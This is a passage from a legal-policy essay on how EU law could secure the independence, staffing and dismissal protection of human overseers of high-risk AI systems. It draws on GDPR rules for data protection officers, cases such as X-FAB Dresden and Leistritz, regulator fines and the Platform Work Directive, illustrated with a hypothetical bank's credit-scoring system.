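The guidance is most useful where it converts percentages of working time into days. A DPO who spends 10% of a 200-day working year on the role has 20 days. Two meetings of the DPO network can take up to four days each with travel, which can leave about 12 days for everything else. An institution that considered 10% reasonable might change its mind after seeing the figure in days.

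The EDPS sets no minimum percentage. It says that larger institutions and those with significant data protection responsibilities should appoint a full-time DPO, and it suggests that part-time DPOs draw up a work plan to show how much time they need. It also warns that size is a poor guide, because small institutions can handle a lot of sensitive data. In its earlier survey, only 19 of the 69 DPOs who responded worked full time.

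According to the EDPS, a deputy DPO must have the same guarantees of independence as the DPO. The bank should likewise give an overseer's substitute the same powers and independence as the overseer. Otherwise, the head of lending could wait until the overseer is on holiday to push through disputed refusals.

The EDPS asks for "adequate support in terms of financial resources" but doesn't say who should control the money. Control affects the overseers' independence because whoever approves their spending can stop an inquiry without ordering them to drop it. For example, overseers who suspect that the system treats applicants with foreign qualifications unfairly might want to pay an outside statistician €5,000 to check. If the head of lending, whose results the study might damage, has to approve the invoice, they can reject it as an ordinary saving.

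Nearly half of the DPOs in the 2024 European survey had no budget at all, so overseers shouldn't expect one by default. The bank could give them a small annual budget to spend on tests and advice without approval. Larger requests could go to the chief risk officer, who should also have to approve any cut to the budget during the year.

### Fixed ratios or written reasons?

Lawmakers could set a staffing ratio, for example a maximum of 28 refusals a day for each overseer, which is 420 minutes divided by 15. An inspector could check it with two numbers, and a bank couldn't argue that its staff were unusually quick. But no single ratio would suit mortgages, chest X-rays and job applications. It would also penalise a bank whose better software cut the time needed for a sound review. And a bank could meet the ratio by hiring people who know nothing about lending.

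A duty to justify staffing in writing avoids these problems but is easier to evade. The bank could write only that two experienced overseers are adequate for its needs.

The better rule would combine the two. Each deployer would measure its own review time, publish the calculation and be bound by the result. The bank could give experienced loan officers applications with planted errors and measure how many minutes they need before extra time stops helping. Since the bank would benefit from a low figure, the overseers should be able to add their objections to the published calculation. Gaube and colleagues similarly include the time allocated to reviewing output in the oversight arrangement, in their example of software that flags bleeding in head scans.

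The bank could set out its own calculation in a few lines. Reviewing 120 refusals and 20 sampled approvals a day, at 15 minutes each, takes 35 hours, or five overseers with seven hours each. To have five at work on an average day, the bank has to employ six, if each is available on 220 of the year's 260 weekdays after holidays, sickness and training. Nobody reviews the other 260 approvals, and the bank has to say so in the document. If refusals rise to 150 a day, the bank must find another seven and a half hours of review time a day or let the extra refusals wait.

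## Freedom from instructions and conflicts of interest

A bank could employ all six overseers, give each 15 minutes per application, and still get the results it wants by telling them what to decide. It could also choose overseers who want the system to succeed. Article 38 of the GDPR addresses both problems for DPOs. Paragraph 3 forbids instructions about their tasks, and paragraph 6 allows them other duties only if these don't create a conflict of interests. Together these rules give DPOs functional independence, meaning nobody may direct how they perform those tasks, though they are otherwise ordinary employees.

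### What counts as an instruction

Under the 2017 guidelines on DPOs from the EU's data protection authorities, an employer may not, for example, tell its DPO what result to reach, how to investigate a complaint, whether to consult the authority or how to interpret data protection law.

The EDPS reads the matching rule for EU institutions as also covering indirect pressure. A DPO on a fixed-term contract may soften her advice if she thinks her renewal depends on it. A part-time DPO may neglect the role if her appraisal mostly covers her other job. The EDPS adds that nobody may approve a DPO's advice before she gives it, and that she should be free to change her audit plan during the year.

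Management can still reject a DPO's advice and discipline a DPO for serious misconduct. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held in *Leistritz* (2022) that the GDPR's protection exists to preserve the DPO's functional independence and doesn't govern the whole employment relationship.

The line between acceptable and unacceptable instructions is harder to draw for an overseer than for a data protection officer (DPO). A bank can let its DPO advise freely because it doesn't have to follow the advice. An overseer's override takes effect, so the bank has a legitimate reason to give overseers rules about lending.

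One workable test is whether an instruction would still make sense if the bank had no AI system. A rule against lending to people in bankruptcy proceedings would, but "check with me before you reverse a score below 400" would not. The test can miss a disguised instruction. If an overseer reverses several refusals of seasonal workers and the head of lending responds by banning loans to seasonal workers the following week, the ban passes the test but still prevents similar reversals. Lending rules should therefore be in writing, apply to every application and need approval from someone outside the lending department.

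The head of lending could still set shifts, approve leave and require training. She could also ask an overseer to explain a decision afterwards. Asking about it beforehand is riskier, because an employee can easily take a boss's question as a hint.

### The X-FAB Dresden judgment

The leading judgment on conflicts of interest is the CJEU's *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023). FC chaired the works council, which represents employees, at the German company X-FAB. In 2015 X-FAB, its parent company and the parent's other German subsidiaries each also appointed him as their DPO. They removed him in December 2017 at the request of Thuringia's data protection authority, and he sued to keep the post at X-FAB. He won in two German courts. X-FAB appealed to the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht), which asked the CJEU when two roles conflict.

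The CJEU held, as a broad principle, that a DPO can't have duties which "could impair the execution of the functions performed by the DPO". In particular, a DPO may not determine the "objectives and methods" of processing personal data, usually known as its purposes and means, because the DPO has to review those choices independently. The Court did not list forbidden jobs. National courts must decide case by case, taking account of the organisation's structure and all the applicable rules, including its internal policies.

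FC lost when the case returned to Germany. The Bundesarbeitsgericht held in *Betriebsratsvorsitzender als Datenschutzbeauftragter* (2023) that a works council chair can't also be the DPO and that the conflict of interest justified removing him. A works council determines the purposes and means of some data processing, so its chair would have been checking decisions he had helped to make. His prominent role in representing the council was enough to rule him out, and the court's press release (Bundesarbeitsgericht, 2023) left open whether an ordinary member could be DPO.

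FC had a conflict because he would have had to review his own decisions. Loyalty to the employer wasn't the problem, since his other job was to represent employees, often against management. The same reasoning would apply to an overseer who had campaigned against the AI system and wanted it to fail.

### What regulators have fined

Regulators were fining organisations for such conflicts before *X-FAB Dresden*. In April 2020, the Belgian authority fined the telecoms company Proximus because its DPO also headed compliance, risk management and audit. Proximus argued that he only advised in those roles. The authority answered that the head of a department decides how the department processes personal data, and so can't supervise that processing independently.

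In September 2022, the Berlin authority announced a fine against a subsidiary of an e-commerce group, though the fine was not yet final. The subsidiary's data protection officer was also managing director of two companies in the group that processed data for the subsidiary. The authority had warned the subsidiary in 2021 and found the same conflict of interest a year later.

One of several recent Polish cases involves Toyota Bank Polska, which scores its customers' creditworthiness. Its DPO worked as an IT auditor and security officer and reported to the director of the security department, according to the Polish data protection authority, UODO (*The Voivodeship Administrative Court dismissed the appeal brought by Toyota Bank Polska*, 2025). That director also managed data processing operations, so the DPO had to check their own boss's work. The court agreed with UODO that the bank had done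 too little to prevent instructions to the DPO. UODO's account doesn't mention any actual instruction from the director, which suggests that the reporting structure was enough for a breach. The bank's human overseers have the same problem if they answer to the head of lending, but the AI Act has no equivalent rule for them.

Toyota Bank had also left its credit profiling out of its processing records and its data protection impact assessment, and UODO fined it more for these omissions than for the DPO's position. The EDPB puts the two fines at €132,000 in total, including about €60,000 for the DPO's position.

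According to Enforcement Tracker's *Polish Postal Service*, Polish Post's DPO also held a management post with authority over security and classified information. In UODO's *Podsumowanie miesiąca* (2026), the authority's president writes that an organisation must analyse the risk in writing before giving its DPO another role. UODO's *News and events* reports that a court overturned a fine on Polish Post in March 2026, but that was probably a separate, much larger fine over voters' data.

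Some organisations have argued that their DPO's two roles were compatible. Specer, a medical company whose chairman was its DPO for almost six years, said that medical confidentiality gave him and the patients the same interests. UODO rejected this argument in *The chairman of a company may not be a DPO* (2025) because an independent DPO has to be able to report problems even when fixing them seems expensive. UODO's *Fines imposed on the Lumus Foundation* (2026) reports that the chair of the foundation's board was its DPO and also approved the analysis that found no conflict. UODO's *Podsumowanie miesięcy* (2026) reports a fine, announced in August 2026, on a bailiff who was the DPO of his own office.

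Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU, fined the telecoms company Telenor in March 2025. Telenor's DPO had lacked a direct reporting line for about a year, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Datatilsynet issued ruling in its investigation into Telenor*. MLex's *Telenor faces Norwegian GDPR fine over privacy compliance failures* (2025) reports that Telenor ended its DPO arrangement after the authority gave notice of the case. The deployer of a high-risk AI system couldn't lawfully do the same, because Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires it to have overseers.

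The table adds smaller fines from Austria and Croatia, which Mondaq's *Conflict of interest and the data protection officer under the GDPR* describes.

| Organisation | Problem with the DPO's position | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Proximus, Belgium, 2020 | Headed compliance, risk management and audit | €50,000 |
| E-commerce subsidiary, Berlin, 2022 | Ran two companies that processed its data | €525,000 |
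| Telenor, Norway, 2025 | No direct reporting line, independence not assessed | About €350,000, partly for weak internal controls |
| Toyota Bank Polska, upheld 2025 | Reported to the director of security | About €60,000 |
| Specer, Poland, 2025 | Chaired the company | About €2,700 |
| Covid testing laboratory, Austria, published 2025 | Was managing director | €5,000 |
| Unnamed company, Croatia, published 2025 | Was its procurator, a key decision-maker | €12,000 |
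| Business information publisher, Croatia, published 2025 | Was a director | €40,000, partly for misclassifying data |
| Polish Post, 2026 | Held a management post in security | €232,379 |
| Lumus Foundation, Poland, 2026 | Chaired the board | About €5,400, including two other breaches |

Many of these are easy cases in which the person in charge supervised themselves. Some of the fines are also very low. Specer's fine comes to roughly €450 per year of the breach, probably less than an outside DPO would have charged.

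### Who has too much at stake to oversee the system?

The AI Act doesn't address overseers' conflicts of interest, so the bank would have to write its own rule. The bank could adapt *X-FAB Dresden* by excluding from oversight anyone who decides what the system is for or how the bank uses it. An ordinary loan officer who works with the software makes neither decision, so she could still be an overseer. The CJEU's broader principle would cover other interests, such as a bonus that depends on the result.

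| Person at the bank | Interest | Suitable as an overseer? |
|---|---|---|
| Manager who chose the software | Every override makes the purchase look worse | No |
| Manager with a savings target for the system | Manual reviews eat into the savings | No |
| AI officer who leads the rollout | Success means that more staff use the system | No |
| Employee campaigning against the system | Overrides support the campaign | No |
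| Loan officer on commission | Earns money by reversing refusals | Only without the commission |
| Loan officer who tested the software before purchase | Slight, if someone else made the decision | Yes |

An AI officer who both promotes and polices AI should not supervise the overseers either, since their overrides could count against the rollout.

Changing jobs doesn't immediately remove a conflict of interest. The EDPS warns that one may arise when a DPO assesses processing they used to run. If the project manager for the rollout joined the oversight team a month later, she would still be judging her own work. The bank could require a year's gap between the two roles.

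A substitute overseer is enough for smaller conflicts. For example, an overseer whose brother applies for a loan should hand that application to a colleague. The EDPS wants institutions to define such situations in advance. The Lumus case shows that someone with a possible conflict shouldn't decide whether it exists.

No rule could remove every interest an overseer has in the outcome. A radiologist who reads scans with an AI tool is also treating the patient, and if she overrides the tool and misses a tumour, people will blame her. The hospital can't detach her from that work without losing the expertise that makes her useful as an overseer, but it can avoid choosing an overseer who led the purchase of the tool or does paid work for its manufacturer.

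### Where overseers should sit

The least disruptive option is to leave the overseers in the lending department and make them independent only when they decide a case. For doctors it may be the only practical choice. Its weakness is that the head of lending would still write their appraisals. The EDPS wants employers to appraise DPOs' protected tasks separately from any other work, with top management contributing to the appraisal of those tasks. Similarly, the bank's chief risk officer could assess the overseers' reviews, while the head of lending assessed their other work.

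The bank could instead move the overseers to a separate unit under the chief risk officer. The EDPS prefers to place DPOs outside operational departments where possible. At this bank, the reviews already take five people all day, and six employees who do nothing else are effectively a separate unit. Having them report to someone else would add no salary and would take them little further from lending, which is the usual objection to such a move. Rotating loan officers through the unit would keep it in touch with lending, although an officer due to return to lending in six months would have a reason to please the head of that department.

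The chief risk officer also has a conflict of interest. She answers for bad loans, and every reversed refusal is a loan that might go bad, so she may prefer overseers who confirm refusals. Internal audit, or someone else outside both departments, should run the quarterly review of confirmed refusals.

External overseers do not depend on the bank for promotion, but they do depend on it to renew their contract. The European Data Protection Supervisor has the same concern about outsourced data protection officers as about those on fixed-term contracts. Outsiders also know less about the bank's customers and rely on the bank for documents. If the software company supplied the overseers, they would be judging their employer's product. External reviewers would be more useful for checking a sample twice a year than for handling 140 applications a day.

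For this bank, the separate unit is the best of the three options. A small lender with one part-time overseer would have to leave her in the lending department, but could pay an outsider to check a sample of her decisions.

### Reporting past a line manager

Suppose an overseer reports that the system refuses too many applicants with foreign qualifications. Her manager, who wants to keep the system, passes this on as "some data quality issues", and the board concludes that the rollout is going well. The manager hasn't instructed or penalised anyone, but the overseer's warning still hasn't reached the board. Direct access to top management would let the overseer deliver it in her own words.

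The EDPS interprets direct reporting by DPOs as contact with senior management without intermediaries. DPOs should take part in senior meetings about data processing and send regular reports that need no intermediate approval. If management intends to reject their advice, they should be able to put a dissenting opinion to the final decision-makers. How often they report also matters. In the 2023 survey, nearly half of respondents said the DPO reported to top management only once or twice a year.

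Companies often compromise with a "dotted line". On an organisation chart, a solid line connects an employee to the manager who controls her workload and appraisal, and a dotted line connects her to someone else she keeps informed. An overseer with a dotted line to the board can raise concerns there, but her manager, the head of lending, can still fill her week with other work or ask to see her report first.

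The EDPS allows a split of this kind. A DPO can belong to a department for administrative purposes, and someone other than the manager she reports to can appraise her. But the organisation chart should show her direct reporting line, and top management must contribute to the appraisal of her DPO work. These conditions make a dotted reporting line much harder for a line manager to undermine.

Overseers should be able to go past their manager about:

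- any instruction, target or hint about how to decide applications
- an error that keeps recurring, or a group that the system seems to treat unfairly
- overrides that someone reverses repeatedly or without written reasons
- a backlog that management won't provide the staff to clear
- a disagreement about pausing or restarting the system
- changes to the override register that the overseer didn't make.

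If the overseers work for the chief risk officer, they also need a way to complain to someone above her, because under the mandate only she can reverse their overrides. A named member of the board's risk committee could receive these complaints.

The rules for Europol, the EU's police agency, set out a procedure that the bank could adapt. If the DPO believes that the agency is breaking its data protection rules, she asks the executive director to fix the problem by a set date. If that fails, she goes to the management board and finally to the EDPS. Without deadlines, a manager can stall a complaint indefinitely by promising to look into it. The bank could introduce the two internal steps itself, but the last one needs a public authority that accepts such referrals.

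### Should the DPO also oversee AI?

DPOs already have a direct reporting line and freedom from instructions, which makes them an obvious choice to monitor an organisation's use of AI. EFDPO supports giving them this role because no law forbids DPOs from taking it on, they know how data moves through the organisation, and most organisations can't spare a full-time employee for AI compliance. EFDPO also cites Article 27(5) of the AI Act, but it misreads the provision, so the citation doesn't support its argument.

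EFDPO accepts that the roles should be separate if the DPO lacks the capacity for both. Many DPOs may lack it, since most internal DPOs in the latest French survey spent no more than a quarter of their working time on DPO duties.

A more serious problem is EFDPO's conclusion that the DPO will often be the ideal person to take responsibility for ensuring compliance with the AI Act. The EDPS says that an institution can't make its DPO responsible for compliance with data protection law, because that would include deciding the purposes and means of processing. Complying with the AI Act involves similar decisions. Under Article 26, the bank must make sure that the input data it controls is relevant and keep the system's logs for long enough. If the DPO made these decisions for the credit-scoring system, she would determine how the bank processes applicants' data and then review her own decisions.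 EFDPO itself says that a DPO can't decide how long to keep personal data.

The DPO could safely advise on the AI system and check how the bank uses it, as long as someone else makes the decisions. Even then, her legal protection wouldn't cover the whole job, because the GDPR bans instructions only about her tasks as DPO. A complaint about applicants' personal data would fall within those tasks, but a complaint that overseers have too little training might not. A bank that combines the roles should therefore state in writing that the ban on instructions also covers her AI work.

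## Protection from dismissal and retaliation

A ban on instructions does little to protect an overseer who expects to lose her job for ignoring a hint. Suppose one of the bank's overseers reverses an unusual number of refusals in spring, and in June the bank dismisses her, citing a reorganisation. She and her colleagues suspect that the overrides were the real reason, and her colleagues will now want to be much surer of an error before they override anything. Point 10 of the bank's mandate forbids anyone to penalise her for using her powers in good faith, but it does not specify who has to prove why she lost her job.

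Several EU and national rules address this problem, but most apply to other people. The closest to her situation is in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, which covers companies that organise work through apps, such as food delivery services. The table lists the rules roughly from weakest to strongest and shows how her case would turn out if each one covered her.

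| Rule | Who has to prove what | What she could win |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary employment law | Differs by country. In Germany the bank usually has to prove a valid reason | Her job or compensation |
| EU whistleblower rules | She proves that she reported a breach and then suffered harm. The bank has to prove a justified reason | Compensation, and interim court orders during the case |
| GDPR, Article 38(3), for DPOs | National rules decide | National law decides |
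| Platform Work Directive, Article 10(2), for platforms' overseers | National rules decide | National law decides |
| German just-cause rule, for many DPOs | The bank has to prove a reason serious enough for instant dismissal | The dismissal is void |
| Prior consent, for DPOs of EU institutions | The employer has to convince an outside authority before it acts | An order to undo the dismissal |

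### Ordinary employment law

The EU has no general law on unfair dismissal, so the overseer's protection depends on the country she works in. In Germany, an employee with more than six months' service in a workplace of more than ten people can make the employer prove a valid reason for dismissal. If the employer can't, the employment continues. But German courts seldom question a decision to reorganise unless it is arbitrary. The bank would have to show that her post no longer existed and that it chose fairly among comparable staff, and it might manage this even if someone planned the reorganisation to get rid of her.

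French law requires a real and serious reason for dismissal. If there was none, the employer or the employee can normally refuse reinstatement, in which case the employee gets compensation on a statutory scale based on length of service. A bank determined to remove an overseer could therefore dismiss them without a valid reason and pay the compensation.

Dismissal law also doesn't cover milder retaliation, such as passing her over for promotion or giving her the worst shifts. German law forbids employers to disadvantage an employee in any way for lawfully exercising her rights, but she generally has to prove the motive. The bank could also argue that overriding a score is her duty rather than her right.

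### Why an override isn't a report

Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive contains most of the protections an overseer would want. It bans dismissal, demotion, withheld promotion, bad appraisals and refusal to renew a temporary contract in retaliation for a report. It covers contractors as well as employees. The person reporting needs only reasonable grounds to believe the information was true.

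The directive protects an overseer only if she reports a breach or a possible breach. Suppose she reverses a refusal because the software read a monthly income of €3,100 as €310. She has corrected a decision but hasn't reported a breach, because a high-risk system doesn't break the AI Act just by making a mistake. The Act requires overseers precisely because systems make mistakes. If she then tells the bank's whistleblowing channel that the head of lending has ordered the team to confirm 98% of refusals, she is reporting a possible breach of Article 26(2), and the directive protects her for doing so.

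If the bank dismisses her in June, it has to prove that it had a justified reason unrelated to Wednesday's report. It might say that she overrode the system too often. A court would then have to decide whether that reason is justified, and Article 26 does not expressly rule it out. The whistleblower rules could therefore protect her for complaining about pressure but not for resisting it.

Overseers could try to close the gap by reporting every override as a suspected breach. The compliance department would then receive many reports about misread payslips, which would make the report about the 98% order harder to find.

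### What the GDPR adds, and what Germany adds to it

Article 38(3) of the GDPR prohibits dismissing or penalising DPOs for performing their tasks, a protection that overseers lack. In *Leistritz*, the CJEU read this ban broadly, to cover any decision that ends the DPO's duties, puts the DPO at a disadvantage or amounts to a penalty. But the ban applies only if the employer acted because of the DPO's tasks, and the GDPR has no special rule on who must prove that. Employers rarely record their motives, which is another reason to be cautious about the low retaliation rates that organisations reported in 2023.

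*Leistritz* shows how much can depend on the employer's motive. A German company appointed its head of legal affairs as DPO in February 2018 and dismissed her that July because it was outsourcing both legal advice and data protection. She had worked there for just under six months, so ordinary German dismissal protection didn't apply yet. The GDPR gave her little protection either, because an employer that outsources a whole function isn't necessarily punishing the person who performs it.

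She relied instead on section 6(4) of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which also applies to company DPOs whose appointment is mandatory. An employer can end a DPO's employment only for just cause, meaning facts so serious that it can't reasonably be expected to wait until the notice period ends. The employer must act within two weeks of learning of those facts. The protection continues for a year after the person stops being DPO, so the employer can't avoid it by removing the title first.

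The Federal Labour Court asked the CJEU whether a member state may go this far. The CJEU said yes in June 2022, because rules on ending employment contracts belong to social policy, where member states may protect workers more strictly than EU law does. But it held that national law may not defeat the GDPR's aims, for instance by forcing a company to keep a DPO who lacks the necessary professional qualities or doesn't carry out the tasks properly. The German court then held the dismissal void.

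*ZS*, decided in February 2023 on the same day as *X-FAB Dresden*, concerned a public IT association in Saxony that removed its DPO from the post. The CJEU applied the same reasoning to removal as it had to dismissal. The difference matters to overseers because a bank that wants fewer overrides can move an overseer back to selling mortgages at the same salary without dismissing her. A rule that protected only her employment contract wouldn't prevent this.

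### Germany's plan to drop the national duty

On 4 December 2025, the German federal government and the leaders of the sixteen states agreed to abolish the national duty on companies to appoint a DPO, which goes beyond the GDPR's requirements. The best-known part of that duty applies when at least 20 people in a company regularly process personal data by computer, whatever the company does with the data. The agreement was a political commitment, so the duty ends only when parliament amends the Federal Data Protection Act.

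The reform would not change the GDPR's own duty to appoint a DPO, so a hospital or a credit agency would normally still need one. But a private company's DPO has just-cause protection only if the appointment is mandatory. At an engineering firm with 50 office staff and no sensitive data, the appointment would become voluntary and the DPO would lose that protection, though the weaker ban in Article 38(3) would still apply.

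Section 38 of the German act contains both the national duty and the clause that extends just-cause protection to company DPOs. DPOs whom the GDPR requires would keep that protection if parliament deleted only the duty, but would lose it if parliament deleted the whole section without replacing it.

Existing DPOs might stay protected for a year after a change in the law. In 2019 the Federal Labour Court applied an earlier version of the law to an employer whose workforce had shrunk below the threshold for a mandatory DPO. It held that the full protection ended at that point and the one-year protection began. A court could treat a change in the law the same way, unless parliament wrote its own transitional rule.

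Protection for overseers would have the same weakness if it depended on the AI Act's duty to appoint them. The Commission can remove uses from the high-risk list in Annex III if they no longer pose a significant risk. Overseers of those systems, including any who had just made themselves unpopular, would then lose their protection along with their legal role.

### Asking permission first

The EU's own institutions work under a stricter rule. They appoint a DPO for three to five years and may end the term early only if the DPO no longer meets the conditions for the job and the EDPS consents. The employer therefore has to justify the dismissal to the EDPS beforehand, whereas in every other system described so far, the employee has to sue after losing the post.

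The European Defence Agency, which helps member states cooperate on defence, tested this rule in 2025. According to *Decision 55/2025 of the European Data Protection Supervisor* (2025), in which most dates are blacked out, the agency asked the EDPS for consent to dismiss its DPO. The EDPS asked for more information and set a deadline. The agency let the deadline pass and dismissed him anyway.

The EDPS learned of the dismissal on 1 September, and the agency admitted the breach and apologised on the day the EDPS asked about it. The agency also sent the missing documents, but too late, because the rule requires consent before a dismissal. It then appointed a successor for four years and described the change as following the "end of mandate" of the former DPO.

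The agency said in its defence that it had no experience of the procedure, had found it hard to reconcile with other requirements and had never meant to undermine the EDPS. It added that nobody had specifically told it not to appoint a new DPO. The EDPS counted the request for consent and the apology in the agency's favour and the new appointment against it, and issued a reprimand on 24 November 2025.

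The decision did not order the agency to reinstate the DPO. It did not depend on how well he had done his job, and it left open whether the agency had a good reason to dismiss him, which the EDPS was examining separately.

Two months later the EDPS adopted binding rules that close most of these gaps. Under the EDPS's *Decisión 01/2026 del Supervisor Europeo de Protección de Datos* (2026), the procedure is now:

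1. The institution tells the DPO that it is asking for consent. It sends the EDPS its reasons and evidence, and promises to leave the DPO's tasks, access and resources unchanged in the meantime.
2. If the request is incomplete, the EDPS sets a deadline for completing it. If the institution misses the deadline, the EDPS refuses consent.
3. The EDPS shows the DPO its intended decision, with a summary of the reasons, and lets the DPO respond.
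4. It normally decides within six weeks. In complex cases it can add up to two periods of eight weeks, so the longest wait is 22 weeks.
5. Consent never applies retroactively.

If an EU institution dismisses its data protection officer (DPO) without the consent of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EDPS now orders it to cancel the dismissal and apply for consent properly. The EDPS can fine an institution that ignores the order up to €25,000 per infringement and up to €250,000 a year in total. It can also step in before a dismissal, for example when a DPO warns that one is imminent.

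In one respect the rules are looser than the regulation they implement. The regulation allows early dismissal only when the DPO no longer meets the conditions for the job. The new rules also let the EDPS consent to early dismissal for objective and proportionate reasons unrelated to the DPO's tasks, provided this doesn't harm the independence of the role. The exception is presumably meant for cases such as a DPO who does the job well but falsifies travel expenses.

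Prior consent works here because there are few people to protect. Each institution needs one DPO, and only 69 DPOs answered the EDPS's earlier survey. The invented bank alone has six overseers, and a national authority would have to cover every bank, hospital and large employer that uses a high-risk system. It would also have to judge whether a junior loan officer was bad at her job, which is much harder from outside than checking a DPO's qualifications.

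### The closest precedent

The Platform Work Directive shows that EU legislators can protect overseers. It became law in October 2024, four months after the AI Act. Article 10(2) of the directive requires platforms to have enough people to oversee and evaluate automated decisions. Like Article 26(2) of the AI Act, it requires these people to have competence, training and authority, but it adds "including for overriding automated decisions". It also protects them from "dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" when they carry out their functions.

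At a food delivery company, such an overseer might reverse the automatic suspension of a courier whom the software had mistaken for a fraudster. The company couldn't lawfully dismiss her or refuse her a promotion for that. The bank's overseer does much the same work for loan applicants but has no equivalent protection. The two laws also overlap, which makes the gap odder. Software that allocates tasks to workers based on their behaviour, or monitors their performance, is also on the AI Act's high-risk list. From December 2027, one person at the delivery company could therefore be an overseer under both laws but protected by only one.

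The final text is broader than the Commission's proposal of December 2021, which protected these people only "for overriding automated decisions or suggestions for decisions". The word "functions" also covers evaluation. At least every two years, a platform must evaluate how its automated decisions affect the people who work through it. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take the necessary steps, which can include no longer using the system. The directive protects an employee who writes such a finding as well as one who reverses a suspension, even though the finding may cost the employer far more.

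The directive's protection from dismissal does not cover the contact person whom platforms must name under Article 11 to discuss decisions with workers. Contact persons need the same competence, training and authority as overseers. But a contact person who admits to a courier that the software was wrong would have to rely on ordinary employment law for protection, unless the platform had also assigned her to oversight.

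### Does the reversed burden of proof cover overseers?

As worded, Article 23 of the Platform Work Directive doesn't protect a head-office employee who reviews the suspensions of couriers or drivers. It bans dismissing "persons performing platform work" for exercising their rights under the directive. If such a person establishes facts that suggest this happened, the platform has to prove it dismissed them for another reason. Article 2 defines these persons as individuals who perform the work organised through the platform, such as couriers and drivers. Article 18 on redress and Article 22 on adverse treatment after a complaint have the same limit.

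An overseer could argue that national courts must make Article 10(2) effective, because a right has no value if nobody can prove a breach of it. The argument has some force, but Article 23 is so specific about whom it covers that a court would probably hesitate to add a group.

Article 21 does help her. It lets courts order a platform to disclose relevant evidence in any proceedings about the directive, and it isn't limited to people who perform platform work. She could ask for her manager's messages, the records of her overrides and the appraisals of colleagues who overrode less often. Such evidence could help someone who has to prove a motive nearly as much as a reversed burden of proof would.

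Lawmakers who wanted to reverse the burden of proof for overseers could follow either of two models. Under the whistleblower directive, a report followed by harm is enough to shift the burden. This works for reports because they are rare. But an overseer who reviews 28 applications a day and overrides 2% of them makes an override about every other day. Any bad appraisal or refused transfer would closely follow one, so the employer would in effect have to justify every unwelcome decision about her. The second model, Article 23, fits her job better because it also requires facts from which a court may presume a link. She might show, for example, that the appraisal mentioned her override rate, or that her marks fell the month after she paused the system.

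### Which states have acted

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian news report based on a count by EUobserver. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive.

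Lithuania only just met the deadline. On the morning of 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*) counted only three member states that had done so. That afternoon, the Lithuanian parliament adopted its changes to the Labour Code (ELTA, *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*), which apply from January (15min, *Nuo sausio*). In Germany, the chamber that represents the federal states was still asking the government for a draft bill in the autumn (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026, *Employees without Employers*).

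Some of the governments that acted went further than others. Estonia's economy minister, Erkki Keldo, said that his country was adopting the directive in its minimal form, according to Tähismaa (2026), in *Valitsus*. The chair of the Lithuanian parliament's human rights committee said that Lithuania was going slightly beyond the minimum. Even a minimal law has to protect overseers, because Article 10(2) is mandatory. But such a law could repeat the directive's words and leave open who must prove the motive, whether "adverse treatment" includes a contract that isn't renewed, and what a court can order.

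Public debate has mostly been about whether couriers and drivers count as employees, so it may not fill those gaps. Haász lists the directive's main effects without mentioning overseers, and the summaries of Article 26(2) similarly leave out authority.

In the other states, an overseer at a private platform can't yet rely on Article 10(2) directly against her employer, because a directive by itself doesn't impose duties on private parties. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and she might be able to claim damages from the state for missing the deadline, but neither is much help immediately after she loses her job.

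### Protected compliance roles

Other EU laws protect the people who run a company's internal controls. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms and search engines must have a head of compliance, whom they may not remove without their management body's prior approval. Under EU banking law, a bank needs the approval of its management body in its supervisory function to remove its head of risk management.

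Board approval is weaker than consent from the EDPS because it comes from inside the company, and a board that agrees with the retaliation can vote for it. But requiring approval stops a single executive from acting alone and forces someone to give the board reasons. At the invented bank, the chief risk officer, who settles disputes about overrides, therefore already has more protection than the overseers who make the overrides.

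Makers of medical devices must have a person responsible for regulatory compliance, whose duties include ensuring that each device is properly checked before release. Under the EU's medical device regulation, this person "shall suffer no disadvantage" within the organisation for properly fulfilling those duties, whether or not they are an employee. The rule sets no special burden of proof and names no remedy, and a manufacturer could argue that the person did not fulfil the duties "properly". Still, it pro­tects outside contractors with a short clause, and Article 26 of the AI Act could have done the same.

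### Does protection shield poor performers?

The law on DPOs suggests that special protection need not stop an employer from removing someone who is bad at the job. Under the EDPS's rules, lack of competence is a ground for consenting to a DPO's dismissal. The CJEU doesn't allow national law to keep an unfit DPO in place. Even under the German just-cause rule, X-FAB could remove a DPO whose role conflicted with his position as works council chair.

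The objection is stronger against just-cause protection than against a ban on retaliation. In *Leistritz*, the company had to keep employing its data protection officer after deciding to outsource the work, although nobody had to show that it wanted to punish the officer. A bank with six overseers will sometimes need fewer, perhaps because it stops offering a type of loan. A rule that blocked every such change would give banks a reason to appoint as few overseers as possible.

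Unlike DPOs, overseers also keep deciding cases while their performance is in dispute. An overseer who reviews 28 applications a day would decide about 840 during a six-week consent procedure and more than 3,000 over 22 weeks. If she were careless, hundreds of people might get a wrong decision. The bank therefore needs to be able to take her off live cases at once, on full pay and with her post kept open. Someone outside the lending department should approve this, since the head of lending could otherwise use it to sideline whoever overrides the system most often.

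The bank also needs better evidence of poor performance than its quarterly review is likely to provide. The review covers 100 applications, or about 17 per overseer. An overseer who gets 10% of her cases wrong could easily have anywhere from zero to four errors in a sample that size. Before dismissing an overseer for poor performance, the bank should have a reviewer decide a few hundred of her cases without seeing her answers, then compare her error rate with her colleagues'.

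### Contractors and expiring contracts

A company can avoid dismissal law by using overseers it does not employ. The company might be able to end a contractor's agreement on a month's notice without giving a reason. If an agency supplies the overseer, the company can ask it to send someone else. The words "or its equivalent" in the Platform Work Directive seem to cover the contractor. To protect the agency worker, a rule has to bind the company as well as the agency, because the agency may not know why the company wanted a replacement.

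Reinstatement also helps contractors less, since a contractor with two months left on her contract would regain only those two months. Compensation based on the work she could have expected would deter retaliation better.

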